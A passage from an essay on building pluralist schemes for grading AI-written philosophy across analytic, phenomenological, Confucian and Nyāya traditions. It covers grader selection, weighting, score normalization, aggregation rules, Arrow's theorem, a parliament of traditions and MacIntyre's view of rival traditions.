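A simple model shows what could happen to the first pool's bias. Let bₖ be the number of extra points that graders on rung k give to their favoured style, and suppose that the next graders inherit a share r of that bias:

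bₖ₊₁ = r · bₖ

Suppose human graders start with a bias of 10 points. After five rungs, the bias falls to about 3.3 points if r is 0.8, stays at 10 if r is 1, and grows to about 16 if r is 1.1.

Either result is plausible. A more competent grader might identify a preference for numbered premises as only a habit, which would lower r. But developers keep the models that the current graders rate highest, and those will often be the models that most strongly share the graders' preferences, which would raise r. Competence, as the first pool defines it, could rise on every rung while the bias also grew, and the scores would look like steady progress.

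Bentham's Bulldog anticipates part of this worry, and writes that graders should assess how well a model reasons and ignore whether it reaches conclusions the graders accept. This is good advice that would stop a utilitarian grader from marking down a well-reasoned Kantian answer.

Advice to grade an essay's skill and ignore its conclusion does not remove disagreements about what skill is. An analytic grader and a Confucian grader could both follow it and still disagree about whether a faithful commentary without a new thesis is skilful. The advice also has an exception, because a sufficiently wrong answer, such as that the Earth is flat, counts as evidence of bad reasoning. Some graders might put the Vedānta view that only one reality ultimately exists in the same category, and their disagreement with the conclusion would then lower the mark for skill.

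The essay acknowledges other doubts. The ideal Kantian might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, so greater competence might not lead to agreement. At some level, recognizing good philosophy might also stop being easier than doing it. As a safeguard, the essay proposes training several different models and trusting them where they agree.

Agreement among the models would mean little if they all descended from the same graders. It would mean more if the builders started separate ladders with analytic, phenomenological, Confucian and Nyāya graders and the top models still agreed. The builders would also need to vary the training data, since models trained on the same texts might agree for that reason. If the ladders diverged, the builders would know that the choice of first graders had lasting effects, but not which ladder to trust.

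The essay also describes an alternative from the researcher Carl Shulman that relies less on philosophers' approval. Developers would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways, some perhaps giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. They would test these systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the most accurate ones about philosophy. This method has the advantage of relying on a track record rather than reputation. But the essay notes that skill at forecasting may not carry over to ethics. The method would also tell us little about a tradition's standards for conduct or ritual, because forecasts don't test them.

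### Quotas, matching and cross-grading

A scheme with human graders can keep one tradition from dominating the pool in three main ways. One is to set quotas, which give each tradition a fixed number of seats, with every grader marking every answer by their own standards. If the four traditions in the invented example have five graders each, the averages are again 62.5 for A and 63.75 for B. With four analytic graders and two from each of the other traditions, A wins by 68 to 63, so allocating seats works like weighting the traditions, although it looks like a recruitment decision.

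Quotas also don't ensure that graders differ in the ways that matter. The new *Chinese Journal of Philosophy* has three editors at Peking University, one in Hawaii and one at Penn State. Its aim is to make different traditions more fruitful for one another (Weinberg, 2026, *New: Chinese Journal of Philosophy*), but it operates in English, which limits who can submit and review. A grading pool with the same mix of countries could contain only people who already publish in English-language journals.

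Matching assigns each tradition's rubric to specialists in that tradition. They can spot a misquoted line or a misunderstood term, and readers can tell whose standards the scores reflect. But nobody outside the tradition checks their grading. Confucian graders could give extra marks to anything that quotes the *Analects*, and the other graders would never see it.

Cross-grading provides that check by having graders apply another tradition's rubric. Suppose Confucian graders give A 50 and B 65, while analytic graders using the same Confucian rubric give A 68 and B 52. Either the rubric leaves out something that Confucians know to look for, or the analytic graders applied their own standards instead. The two groups could then compare their reasons for the marks they gave a few answers. Simply averaging the two sets of marks would be a mistake, because it would let analytic taste affect the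 Confucian score.

The Foundational Questions Institute uses a form of cross-grading in its essay contests. Entrants to *How Quantum is Life?* must rate three assigned essays before they can become finalists, and expert judges then rate the finalists' anonymized entries. Entrants compete for the same prizes, so they have a reason to mark each other down. Graders in a pluralist scheme would have less reason to do so, unless they thought a low score for a rival tradition's favourite would help their own favourite.

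Matching seems the best way to produce the scores, with cross-grading on a sample to find problems in the rubrics. To rely less on any one certifying institution, the builders could recruit half of each tradition's specialists through one network and half through a rival. For example, half the phenomenologists could come through the Gourmet Report's evaluators and half through the Pluralist's Guide. If the two halves gave similar marks, the choice of network would matter less.

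If two systems each answer 100 questions and five specialists from each of four traditions mark every answer, the specialists must give 4,000 marks. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of work by people who are hard to find. Specialists could instead mark a random tenth of the answers and leave the rest to an LLM judge. The builders should then test the judge separately for each tradition, and stop using it for any tradition where it disagrees with the specialists more than they disagree with each other.

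## How scores are weighted and combined

Even with good graders and careful rubrics, the four marks each system receives in the invented example don't determine which system is better. The builders still have to decide how much each tradition's marks count, whether a point from one tradition is worth the same as a point from another, and which rule combines the marks.

### Equal weights

System B's lead of 1.25 points depends on each tradition having a weight of one quarter. Let w be the weight of analytic philosophy, and let the other three traditions share the rest equally, so that each has (1 − w)/3. The totals are then

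A = 90w + (40 + 50 + 70)(1 − w)/3 = 53.3 + 36.7w

B = 60w + (70 + 65 + 60)(1 − w)/3 = 65 − 5w

A is ahead when 41.7w is greater than 11.7, or when w is above 0.28. A builder who gave analytic philosophy slightly more than a quarter of the weight would therefore announce a different winner. If we vary the other weights in the same way, A also wins when phenomenology has less than about 22%, Confucianism less than about 18%, or Nyāya more than a third.

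Builders who use equal weights must still decide what to weight equally, and they can do so without noticing. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scores answers by five criteria from deontology, four from utilitarianism and five from virtue ethics. Its overall average weights each criterion equally, so utilitarianism gets 29% of the total and the other two get 36% each. Weighting the three frameworks equally instead would change each overall score by at most 0.4 points and leave the order the same. But when a lead is as small as B's, a similar unnoticed choice could decide the result.

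### Grounds for unequal weights

One reason to weight moral theories unequally is that some have more adherents than others. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) describes a common approach in AI research that weights each theory by the share of people who endorse it. The main difficulty is deciding whom to count. Counting professional philosophers would give analytic philosophy most of the weight, while counting everyone brought up with Confucian ideas about family could put Confucianism well ahead.

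Builders could also give more weight to a tradition with a larger literature, because its members have had longer to test and refine their standards. But the size of a surviving literature partly reflects luck and patronage. Stoicism, for example, would do badly on this measure because Chrysippus's books have not survived.

Relevance to the question is a more promising basis for weighting, since a tradition may have little bearing on some topics. *EigenBench* (2025) compares language models' answers by several written value systems, including one for deep ecology, the view that nature has value apart from its usefulness to people. Few of the scenarios involved deep ecology, so many comparisons ended in ties and the scores were less certain. Lowering a tradition's weight on such questions would reduce the noise. However, whoever judges relevance can exclude a tradition by calling it irrelevant,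 and a lack of relevant questions may be the fault of whoever wrote the question set.

Szabo and Modgil let the weights differ between the options being compared. In their example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin. The insulin's value depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot can't predict well, so they reduce utilitarianism's weight only when evaluating the insulin. They prove that many rules for combining scores can then rank the option every theory prefers below the alternative. They regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and not necessarily as a flaw.

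Weights can reasonably vary from question to question, but every answer to the same question should have the same weights. Otherwise, one answer can beat another that every group of graders prefers. Suppose analytic graders give one answer 80 and a second 85, while Confucian graders give them 50 and 55. If the builders give the analytic score 80% of the weight for the first answer, because it is mostly argument, and 20% for the second, because it is mostly commentary, the first wins by 74 to 61.

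The last ground for weighting is credence, or how likely a tradition is to be right. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty often recommend maximizing expected choiceworthiness, which means multiplying the value each theory assigns to an option by one's credence in that theory and adding the results. *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) uses the example of a white lie. A consequentialist theory gives lying 8 and honesty 5, while a deontological theory gives them 0 and 10. Someone who finds the theories equally plausible gets 4 for lying and 7.5 for honesty.

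The obvious objection to using credences in a grading scheme is that they would be the builders' own, and people usually have most confidence in the tradition that trained them. It is also unclear what it means for a whole tradition to be right. Mencius and Xunzi cannot both be right about human nature, but their books could both be excellent Confucian philosophy.

### Whether 70 means the same in every tradition

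A weighted sum assumes that points from different traditions are worth the same. But Confucian graders may be stricter or more lenient than analytic ones, just as graders in different languages may be.

When scores are averaged, strictness alone doesn't change which system ranks higher. If the Nyāya graders took 25 points off both systems, both averages would fall by 6.25 and B would keep its lead. Differences in spread can change the ranking. The analytic graders' marks for A and B are 30 points apart, while the Nyāya graders' marks are only 10 points apart. The Nyāya graders may see less difference between the systems, or they may dislike extreme marks. If they feel as strongly as the analytic graders do, widening their gap to 30 points to reflect that would put A ahead by 3.75.

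*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) describes an extreme case of this problem. If one moral theory measures value in units of well-being and another in millionths of a unit, the second theory's numbers will dominate any sum. The paper adds that it isn't clear how to put theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology on a common scale, and that their judgments may be fundamentally incomparable.

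### Scaling by range and by variance

Builders can try to correct for this by rescaling each tradition's marks. Scaling by range sets the lowest mark to 0 and the highest to 1:

s′ = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Scaling by variance divides each mark's distance from the tradition's average by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the marks are spread:

s′ = (s − average) / standard deviation

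With only two systems, scaling by range gives 1 to the system that a tradition's graders prefer and 0 to the other. A gets 1 from the analytic and Nyāya graders and B gets 1 from the phenomenological and Confucian graders, so they tie 2–2. Scaling by variance also produces a tie, because every preference becomes +1 against −1. Both methods treat the Nyāya graders' 10-point preference as equal in strength to the analytic graders' 30-point preference.

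The two methods can disagree when there are more systems. Suppose Systems C and D enter and get the marks below.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic | 90 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Phenomenological | 40 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Confucian | 50 | 65 | 65 | 50 |
| Nyāya | 70 | 60 | 65 | 65 |
| **Mean of the marks** | **62.5** | **63.75** | **61.25** | **65** |
| **Mean after scaling by range** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
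| **Mean after scaling by variance** | **+0.21** | **−0.21** | **0** | **0** |

D wins on the original marks, all four systems tie after scaling by range, and A wins after scaling by variance. A gains from scaling by variance because the analytic and Nyāya graders put two systems in the middle. This makes the standard deviation of their marks small relative to their range, so the system they place first ends up further above the average.

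*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* discusses the same choice for moral theories. The philosopher Ted Lockhart had proposed scaling by range. Andrew Sepielli found this arbitrary, and asked why we should equalize the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point about people's preferences. The article defends scaling by variance as the most plausible way to give every theory "equal say". It gives two formal definitions of equal say and tentatively concludes that only variance scaling follows from reasonable assumptions under both.

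Equal say is a principle of fairness, so it doesn't show that a Confucian 70 and an analytic 70 represent equally good work. Scaling also removes real differences in how much the choice between answers matters to each tradition. If the Confucian graders think A and B are almost equally good on a question about quantum mechanics and give them 61 and 60, scaling by range within that question turns those scores into 1 and 0.

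The article recommends scaling across all the decisions someone might face, partly because scaling within each decision can lead to choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. For a grading scheme, this suggests using one scale for the whole set of questions. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which it calculates from a representative set of actions that may not include the ones under comparison. The builders could similarly set each tradition's scale by having its graders mark the same 50 reference essays, so that new systems wouldn't change it. The scale would still depend on which essays they chose. If most were analytic, the Confucian graders might find them all similarly unhelpful and give them similar marks, and scaling would then magnify small differences between later Confucian scores.

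Leicht's fixed-sum method divides a set number of points among the options in proportion to each theory's scores. With 100 points per tradition, B wins by an average of 51.6 to 48.4. Unlike the other two methods, this one gives strict graders extra influence, because marks of 20 and 10 become a two-to-one split, while marks of 90 and 80 become a nearly even one.

### Mean, median, minimum and maximum

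Even if the builders accept the original marks and weight each tradition equally, the result depends on the aggregation rule, and each common rule suggests a different idea of good philosophy.

| Rule | A | B | Good philosophy is work that... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62.5 | 63.75 | has the most merit overall, counting every tradition |
| Median | 60 | 62.5 | does well with traditions in the middle, however strongly the others feel |
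| Minimum | 40 | 60 | no tradition considers poor |
| Maximum | 90 | 70 | is outstanding by at least one tradition's standards |

AI benchmarks usually take the mean of their scores. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) says that this follows "unspoken utilitarian principles", because gains on one task can make up for losses on another. The mean uses all the information in the marks but lets graders exaggerate. If the Nyāya graders wanted A to win, they could mark B at 54 instead of 60, and A would lead by a quarter of a point.

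The median limits this. With four traditions it is the average of the middle two marks, so the analytic graders could give A anything from 70 to 100 without changing its result. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) recommends the median, or a mean that leaves out extreme values, to stop a theory with little support from dominating by assigning enormous values. That danger is smaller when marks run from 0 to 100, because a tradition with 10% of the weight can change a mean by at most 10 points. The median can also leave out an unusual mark that a tradition's graders have good reasons for giving.

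Under the minimum, the phenomenologists alone decide A's result. This rule suits someone who wants a system that readers from every tradition can use. But it encourages cautious writing, and one group that dislikes all AI philosophy could determine every score. The minimum is also more sensitive than the mean to how strictly each group grades. If the Nyāya graders took 25 points off both systems, B's lowest mark would fall to 35 and A would win with 40.

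The maximum may be closest to how people judge great philosophers, since few readers think less of Husserl because his work would not meet Nyāya standards. It rewards specialists and protects unusual work from hostile graders. It is also the easiest of the four rules to exploit, because a developer needs only one tradition with generous graders.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to include in training to put a given model at the top under some of these rules. On a suite of 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the typical model needed 13 tasks under the mean, 12 under the median and 22 under the mean win rate, which measures how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. A scheme that used the mean win rate might therefore be harder to cheat by training on a few traditions'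 questions. But the mean win rate normally produces the same ranking as the Borda count, which a developer can manipulate by entering near-copies of a model.

### Arrow's theorem

Builders who decide that marks from different traditions are not comparable at all can still use the order in which each tradition's graders rank the systems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a limit on what any rule for combining such rankings can achieve. With at least three systems and at least two traditions, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

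- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, so that if A is above B and B is above C, A is above C.
- If every tradition ranks one system above another, so does the result.
- The order of any two systems depends only on how each tradition ranks those two, and not on how they compare with a third. This is independence of irrelevant alternatives.
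- No tradition is a dictator whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.

Majority voting between pairs of systems fails the second condition. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a set of logic questions, with accuracy, speed and brevity as the voters. GPT-4 ranks above Qwen1.5 on two of the three, Qwen1.5 ranks above GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 ranks above GPT-4 on two.

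Such cycles could mislead a developer who compares each new version of a model only with the previous one. Suppose three traditions rank four versions, from best to worst, as 2-1-4-3, 1-4-3-2 and 3-2-1-4. A majority prefers version 2 to version 1, version 3 to version 2, and version 4 to version 3. After three updates, each preferred by a majority, the developer has version 4, which every tradition ranks below version 1.

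The theorem doesn't apply when there are only two systems, as in the original example, though a majority vote in that example ends in a tie. It also doesn't apply if the marks are comparable, because adding System C cannot change the means of A and B. But scaling the marks can make the ranking of A and B depend on a third system again. Suppose A and B are tied after scaling by range, and a third system is added that gets 30 from the analytic graders and marks between A's and B's from everyone else. The analytic range doubles, B's scaled analytic score rises from 0 to 0.5, and B now leads by 2.5 to 2. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, says that no scaling method can avoid this kind of dependence if it respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator.

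Arrow's result also leaves open how often majority cycles occur in practice. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues searched a benchmark with 57 subjects and found at least one cycle in 51 of them. But across nearly 200,000 combinations of subjects, models and criteria, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 94%, compared with 67% for random rankings. It always gave one when the criteria were three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time when they were one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The standards of different philosophical traditions are probably more like the mixed criteria, since they differ in kind, though nobody has tested this.

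Majority voting avoids cycles when the traditions' preferences are single-peaked. This means that the systems can be placed on a line, for example from the most formal to the most literary, and that each tradition has a favourite point on it and likes systems less the further they are from that point. With an odd number of traditions, majority voting then gives a consistent ranking and also meets Arrow's conditions about unanimity, irrelevant alternatives and dictators. The line need not be obvious in advance, but traditions that prize several unrelated qualities are less likely to fit one.

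If there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues suggest checking whether one system still beats every other. If none does, they take the smallest group whose members all beat every system outside it and publish that as a shortlist. Of 80 datasets from another collection, 40 had a consistent ranking and 21 more had a clear winner. All but one of the remaining 19 had a shortlist smaller than the full set of systems. This is a reasonable procedure for a pluralist scheme if someone is willing to choose from the shortlist on other grounds.

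### Diversity and stability

Inspired by Arrow's theorem, Zhang and Hardt (2024) test AI benchmarks more directly in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating tasks as voters and models as candidates. They measure a benchmark's diversity by how much model rankings differ from task to task, and its stability by how little the overall ranking moves after changes that should not matter.

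In seven benchmarks that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task but should leave their order the same. They searched for the amounts of noise that would change the overall ranking most. For eleven benchmarks based on rankings, they started with the top fifth of models and looked for weaker models whose addition would most rearrange that top fifth.

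The more the tasks disagreed, the less stable the rankings were. The correlation was 0.96 for the benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those based on rankings, where missing data may have blurred the relationship. Zhang and Hardt also found that a single model could move across 86% of the ranking in OpenLLM, a diverse collection of tasks, compared with 33% in SuperGLUE, whose tasks largely agree. GLUE's tasks also largely agreed, but a model could still move across 72% of its ranking. These are worst cases, so ordinary changes would usually have smaller effects.

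The noise test is especially relevant to a pluralist scheme because, in the formula that Zhang and Hardt use, adding noise to a task affects the ranking exactly as reducing its weight would. Their first result therefore also means that weights matter most when the voters disagree. If the graders from all four traditions preferred B, B would win under any weights, and one tradition would have been enough. The reason for having a pluralist scheme is that traditions disagree, and this disagreement makes the choice of weights so influential.

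### A profile with no total

The builders could instead publish a profile, which lists each tradition's score without a total. A profile needs no weights, avoids any claim that 20 points gained in phenomenology can make up for 20 points lost in Nyāya, and keeps failures visible. *FaithfulBench* reports its results religion by religion, and two traditions have average scores below zero, meaning that the models' advice to users who had not mentioned their faith went against those traditions on balance. An overall average could have hidden this if other traditions scored higher.

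A profile can still justify some comparisons. In *MoReBench*'s table of final answers on five ethical theories, Gemini 2.5 Flash ties with Gemini 2.5 Pro on Aristotle and scores higher on the other four, so no set of weights could put Pro ahead. The ranking of Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, however, depends on the weights. Opus leads 64.8 to 64.2 when the theories count equally. But Sonnet scores higher on Bentham and Aristotle, and would lead overall if Bentham had more than about 44% of the weight and the other theories shared the rest.

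Builders who report a profile still have to decide which traditions appear and where to divide them. Readers will compare a 90 in one row with a 40 in another even if the scales differ, and a long profile is hard to take in. *Metritocracy* (2025) studies how to choose a smaller set of measures that still represents the full set, but whoever chooses that set also decides which traditions readers will notice.

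Readers could supply their own weights. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a benchmark that records a model's results on several criteria and lets users request a total using weights they choose. A reader who gave analytic philosophy 40% and divided the rest equally would see A win by 68 to 63. This is attractive for individuals, though many will probably keep the default weights.

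Anyone who uses these scores to train a model has to combine them, because the reward in reinforcement learning is usually a single number. If a change raises the analytic score by 5 points and lowers the Confucian score by 4, the developer has to decide whether the reward should go up or down. Wu and Bodhwani also accept that combining preferences can be useful when a system must choose an action.

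Someone choosing among finished systems may be able to pick more than one. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) considers users who try the top three models on a leaderboard to find one they like. A single ranking can leave a large group of like-minded users with nothing suitable in the top three, so the paper turns to voting methods that would give such groups a fair share of the places. If the builders could recommend two systems, they could choose A and B, and an analytic philosopher and a phenomenologist would each find one worth using.

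A university that can afford only one system has to combine the scores somehow, even if it never writes down a formula. Suppose its committee reads the profile, treats the three non-analytic traditions alike and picks A because of its impressive 90. If the committee was judging overall merit, it gave analytic philosophy more than 28% of the weight, perhaps without knowing it.

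## Who settles conflicts between traditions

An aggregation rule can settle a disagreement only if every group of graders has given a mark and the groups agree on what they are marking. Traditions can also disagree about whether to give a mark or what is being marked, and then somebody has to decide before there are marks to combine.

### Three kinds of conflict

The mildest conflict is over how good an answer is. In the invented example, the analytic graders give System A 90 and the phenomenologists give it 40. Both groups accept that A has written philosophy and that their standards apply to it. Once the builders have chosen weights and a rule for combining the scores, they can compute a result, though both groups may dislike it.

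Graders may also disagree about whether an answer is philosophy at all. Suppose a user asks how to mourn his father, and a system describes the traditional rites and the state of mind in which to perform each one. The Confucian graders give the answer 85, the phenomenologists 60 and the Nyāya graders 50. The analytic graders consider it advice on etiquette and leave the score blank. If the builders count the blank as zero, the average is 48.75, and if they leave it out, the average is 65. They can't use the other three scores to choose between these averages, because the dispute is about whether there should be a fourth score.

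Conflicts over which standard applies to a question are even harder to settle. In the *Analects*, a duke praises a man as upright for testifying against his own father, who had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that among upright people in his country, fathers and sons cover for each other. Suppose a user asks whether to report his father for theft, and a system answers that the law applies equally to everyone. An analytic grader who thinks the question is about impartial justice scores the answer 90, while a Confucian grader who thinks it is about what a son owes his father scores it 30. Averaging the scores to 60 amounts to treating the question as half about justice and half about family, a view neither grader holds.

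Sim (2009), in *Categories and Commensurability in Confucius and Aristotle*, reports the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's claim that Confucians and Aristotelians agree on some points about the virtues, but that each system has its own standards of interpretation and explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Comparative Philosophy* describes a more radical view, that people cannot even state one tradition's questions and answers meaningfully in another. That view seems too strong for the stolen sheep case, since both graders understand that the son must either testify or refuse.

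### The designer, a panel or the user

The simplest arrangement is to let the scheme's designer decide. Responsibility is then clear, and similar cases get similar rulings. The designer can also publish the rulings before any system has answered, which makes it harder to favour a particular system. But a designer trained in an analytic department may find it so obvious that the answer about mourning is etiquette that they leave it out without realising they have made a ruling. Designers also can't foresee every conflict, so some rulings will come after they have seen which systems benefit.

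A mixed panel could discuss each case instead. Its members can discover that they disagree less than their marks suggest. The analytic graders might learn that the answer about mourning includes a claim about why grief needs a fixed form, and agree to mark that claim. A panel can also propose new options, such as separate marks for the advice and the reasons behind it.

However, some traditions train people for open debate more than others do. An analytic or Nyāya philosopher may be used to pressing an objection until the other side concedes, while a Confucian who thinks one should disagree gently could lose the argument without being wrong. Deferring to the specialist, as the funding panels Lamont studied often did, doesn't help either, because when the dispute is over whether a question concerns justice or family, each side has its own specialist.

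The builders could also let the user pick a tradition, which is probably the best way to decide which standard applies to a personal question. The man with the thieving father presumably knows whether he is asking how to be a good son or a good citizen, and his choice doesn't commit anyone else. This works less well for people who belong to no tradition. MacIntyre's initial answer to how such a person should choose between rival traditions, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, was "that will depend upon who you are and how you understand yourself". This may be true, but it is hard to turn into a list of options for users.

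If users choose which tradition settles a conflict, a user who has already decided to protect his father can choose Confucianism because it supports that decision. A university comparing two systems for thousands of students has no single user to ask.

### A parliament of traditions

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have proposed a procedure that gives every side some influence. In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post about his work with Toby Ord, Bostrom (2009) describes an imaginary parliament where each moral theory a person finds plausible has delegates in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who gave egoism a 90% probability and utilitarianism 10% might live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on risks to humanity's survival, because the utilitarian delegates would give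 up their influence on other issues to get this.

Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom and Ord therefore have the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, so even a small group's votes matter. The option with the most votes actually always wins. Bostrom calls the model a metaphor that is probably not exactly right, and he leaves many details open.

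Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, call the lottery rule proportional chances voting. Before each vote, delegates may trade votes on one motion for votes on another or propose a compromise. They illustrate this with Kira, who is choosing dinner and divides her belief among four views. She gives 40% to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to one that adds vertebrates, 10% to one that adds all animals (including clams), and 20% to a rule against eating pork.

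| Dish | Views that permit it | Kira's confidence that it is permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Human welfare | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | Vertebrate welfare, no pork | 50% |
| Lentil curry | All animals, no pork | 30% |

My Favourite Theory leads to the pie, and choosing the dish most likely to be permissible leads to the linguine. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

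That verdict is open to doubt. Kira would enjoy the linguine more than the curry, so the 70 delegates for human and vertebrate welfare prefer it, and the 20 who oppose pork accept either. Only 10 delegates object to clams, and they have little to trade in a single vote. They could get the curry by trading votes on other motions, so the result depends on how many decisions the parliament takes together. Newberry and Ord recognize a dilemma in choosing that number. If the parliament takes decisions one at a time, it can make a series of choices that is worse according to every theory than another available series. Taking all of a person's decisions at once avoids this, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide.

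In a grading scheme, each tradition would send delegates in proportion to its weight. They should probably vote on rules rather than marks. Trading votes on rules is less troubling than trading marks. If the Confucian delegates gave System A ten extra points in return for help with System B, the marks would no longer measure what either group thought of the work.

Suppose each of the four traditions has 25 delegates. The Confucians want guidance on ritual to count as philosophy, and the Nyāya delegates want the word of a reliable authority to count as evidence. All the other delegates mildly oppose each proposal, so each would lose a separate majority vote by 75 to 25. If the two groups trade votes, each proposal gets 50. Opponents who expect a lottery to decide the outcome now see an even chance of defeat, so they have good reason to compromise. They might accept guidance on ritual if the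 answer also explains why the rite suits the person's loss.

Newberry and Ord claim that a parliament finds such compromises more easily than a weighted sum does. Imagine that only Confucian and analytic delegates vote, and that the Confucians have a share p of the seats. One rule is worth 100 to the Confucians and 10 to the analytic delegates, another is worth 10 and 100, and a compromise is worth c to each. With weights equal to the seats, the weighted sum chooses the compromise if

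c > 10 + 90p and c > 100 − 90p

If each side votes for its favourite and a lottery decides, the Confucians get 10 + 90p on average and the analytic delegates get 100 − 90p. Delegates who care only about averages will therefore accept the compromise exactly when the weighted sum would choose it. With equal seats, both procedures reject a compromise worth 50 to each side, because the lottery is worth 55. The parliament does better than the weighted sum only if its delegates dislike gambling or can trade votes on other motions.

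A clearer advantage is that nobody has to decide whether 10 points for a Confucian equal 10 for an analytic philosopher, because each side judges offers on its own scale. Like any scheme with fixed shares, it is also unaffected when a tradition splits.

The main difficulty is allocating the seats. In the moral case, a person's beliefs determine how many seats each theory gets, but a grading scheme has no such person, so its builders must return to the arguments about weights. The lottery trick also works only if the delegates don't know about it, and Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would find out. Builders could use language models as delegates, though the models' training data may describe the trick. A real lottery would preserve the incentive to compromise, but it would occasionally adopt a rule that almost every delegate had voted against.

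Newberry and Ord also acknowledge that political theorists have not agreed on the best kind of parliament, and that working out every detail may be about as hard as designing an ideal government. A grading scheme could start more modestly, with something like a yearly meeting where representatives of the traditions bargain over a short list of disputed rules.

### MacIntyre on rival traditions

MacIntyre denied that any neutral third party could settle disputes between moral traditions. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that standards of rational argument develop within traditions. Grant explains in *Thomist or Relativist?* that MacIntyre accepted that everyone must respect formal principles such as non-contradiction, but thought these are not enough to decide between rival ethical positions. On this view, a panel that appealed to "reason as such" would be using the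 standards of one tradition, often modern liberalism.

MacIntyre nevertheless thought that one tradition could prove superior to another, and Grant sets out the steps. Every tradition has problems that its members recognize by their own standards. If they repeatedly fail to solve these problems, the tradition enters what MacIntyre calls an epistemological crisis. Some members may then learn a rival tradition from the inside, until they can see their own from its point of view. They have good reason to change sides if the rival explains why their tradition ran into the problem, solves or removes the problem, and is not in a crisis itself. They don't need a neutral standard to decide this, because they identify the problem by the old tradition's standards and explain it by the new one's.

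MacIntyre's model for this kind of inquiry is Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose tradition he eventually joined. Aquinas knew both Augustine's theology and Aristotle's philosophy well, and used each to find weaknesses in the other. MacIntyre regards the resulting answers as the best so far rather than as final. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, quotes him: "we are never in a position to claim that now we possess the truth".

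A grading scheme built on this idea would keep a record of solved problems instead of a table of scores. For each problem, it would list:

- the problem as members of the tradition state it, with their failed attempts to solve it
- the proposed solution, and which rival tradition it draws on
- the explanation of why the earlier attempts failed
- how many members accept the solution, and the reasons of those who don't
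- any serious problems the rival has failed to solve

Suppose Confucian scholars agree that covering for one's family can protect corrupt officials, and that they have no satisfactory reply. An AI system uses analytic work on conflicting duties to argue that a son whose father stole a sheep may refuse to testify against him but must return the sheep. It adds that earlier replies failed because they treated loyalty and concealment as a single duty. If 12 of 15 Confucian graders accept this as a solution in their own terms, that would be better evidence of the system's ability than a score of 90 from analytic graders. The analytic graders already liked the method, whereas the Confucian graders had reason to resist help from a rival tradition.

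The record would also have large gaps. Most answers don't address a crisis in anyone's tradition, and few graders know two traditions from the inside. Members can refuse indefinitely to take a rival seriously, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing in MacIntyre's account guarantees that the better tradition will win. Nor does a tradition's acceptance of a view prove that the view is better. In Lutz's summary of MacIntyre's history, condemnations at Paris and Oxford in 1277 made Aquinas's philosophy dangerous to teach, and his critic John Duns Scotus became more influential. MacIntyre considers this a decline that leading members of the tradition mistook for progress.

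Critics have objected that MacIntyre's method depends on the standards of his own tradition and so does not escape relativism. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel, 2015) argues that they are mistaken. Either way, a test based on solving acknowledged problems suits some traditions better than others. A follower of Zhuangzi who tells stories to loosen the reader's certainties may not think of philosophy as solving problems, and so may never recognize a crisis.

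### Shulman's test on checkable questions

Carl Shulman's alternative to the escalating ladder would choose a way of reasoning by its track record on checkable questions and then trust it on philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog calls these ways of reasoning "epistemic constitutions". AI systems with different constitutions could differ in how they use intuition and simplicity, whether they trust judgments about particular cases over general principles, or how they extend evidence from observable to unobservable matters.

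Choosing judges by their track record is attractive for a pluralist scheme because traditions that disagree about good reasoning can still agree on results. Analytic philosophers and Confucians may never agree on who reasons well about family duty, but they can agree on whether a forecast came true. MacIntyre might object that even observation depends on theory, since ancient astronomers saw chinks in a celestial sphere where modern ones see stars. But ancient and modern astronomers could both check whether an eclipse happened on the date forecast.

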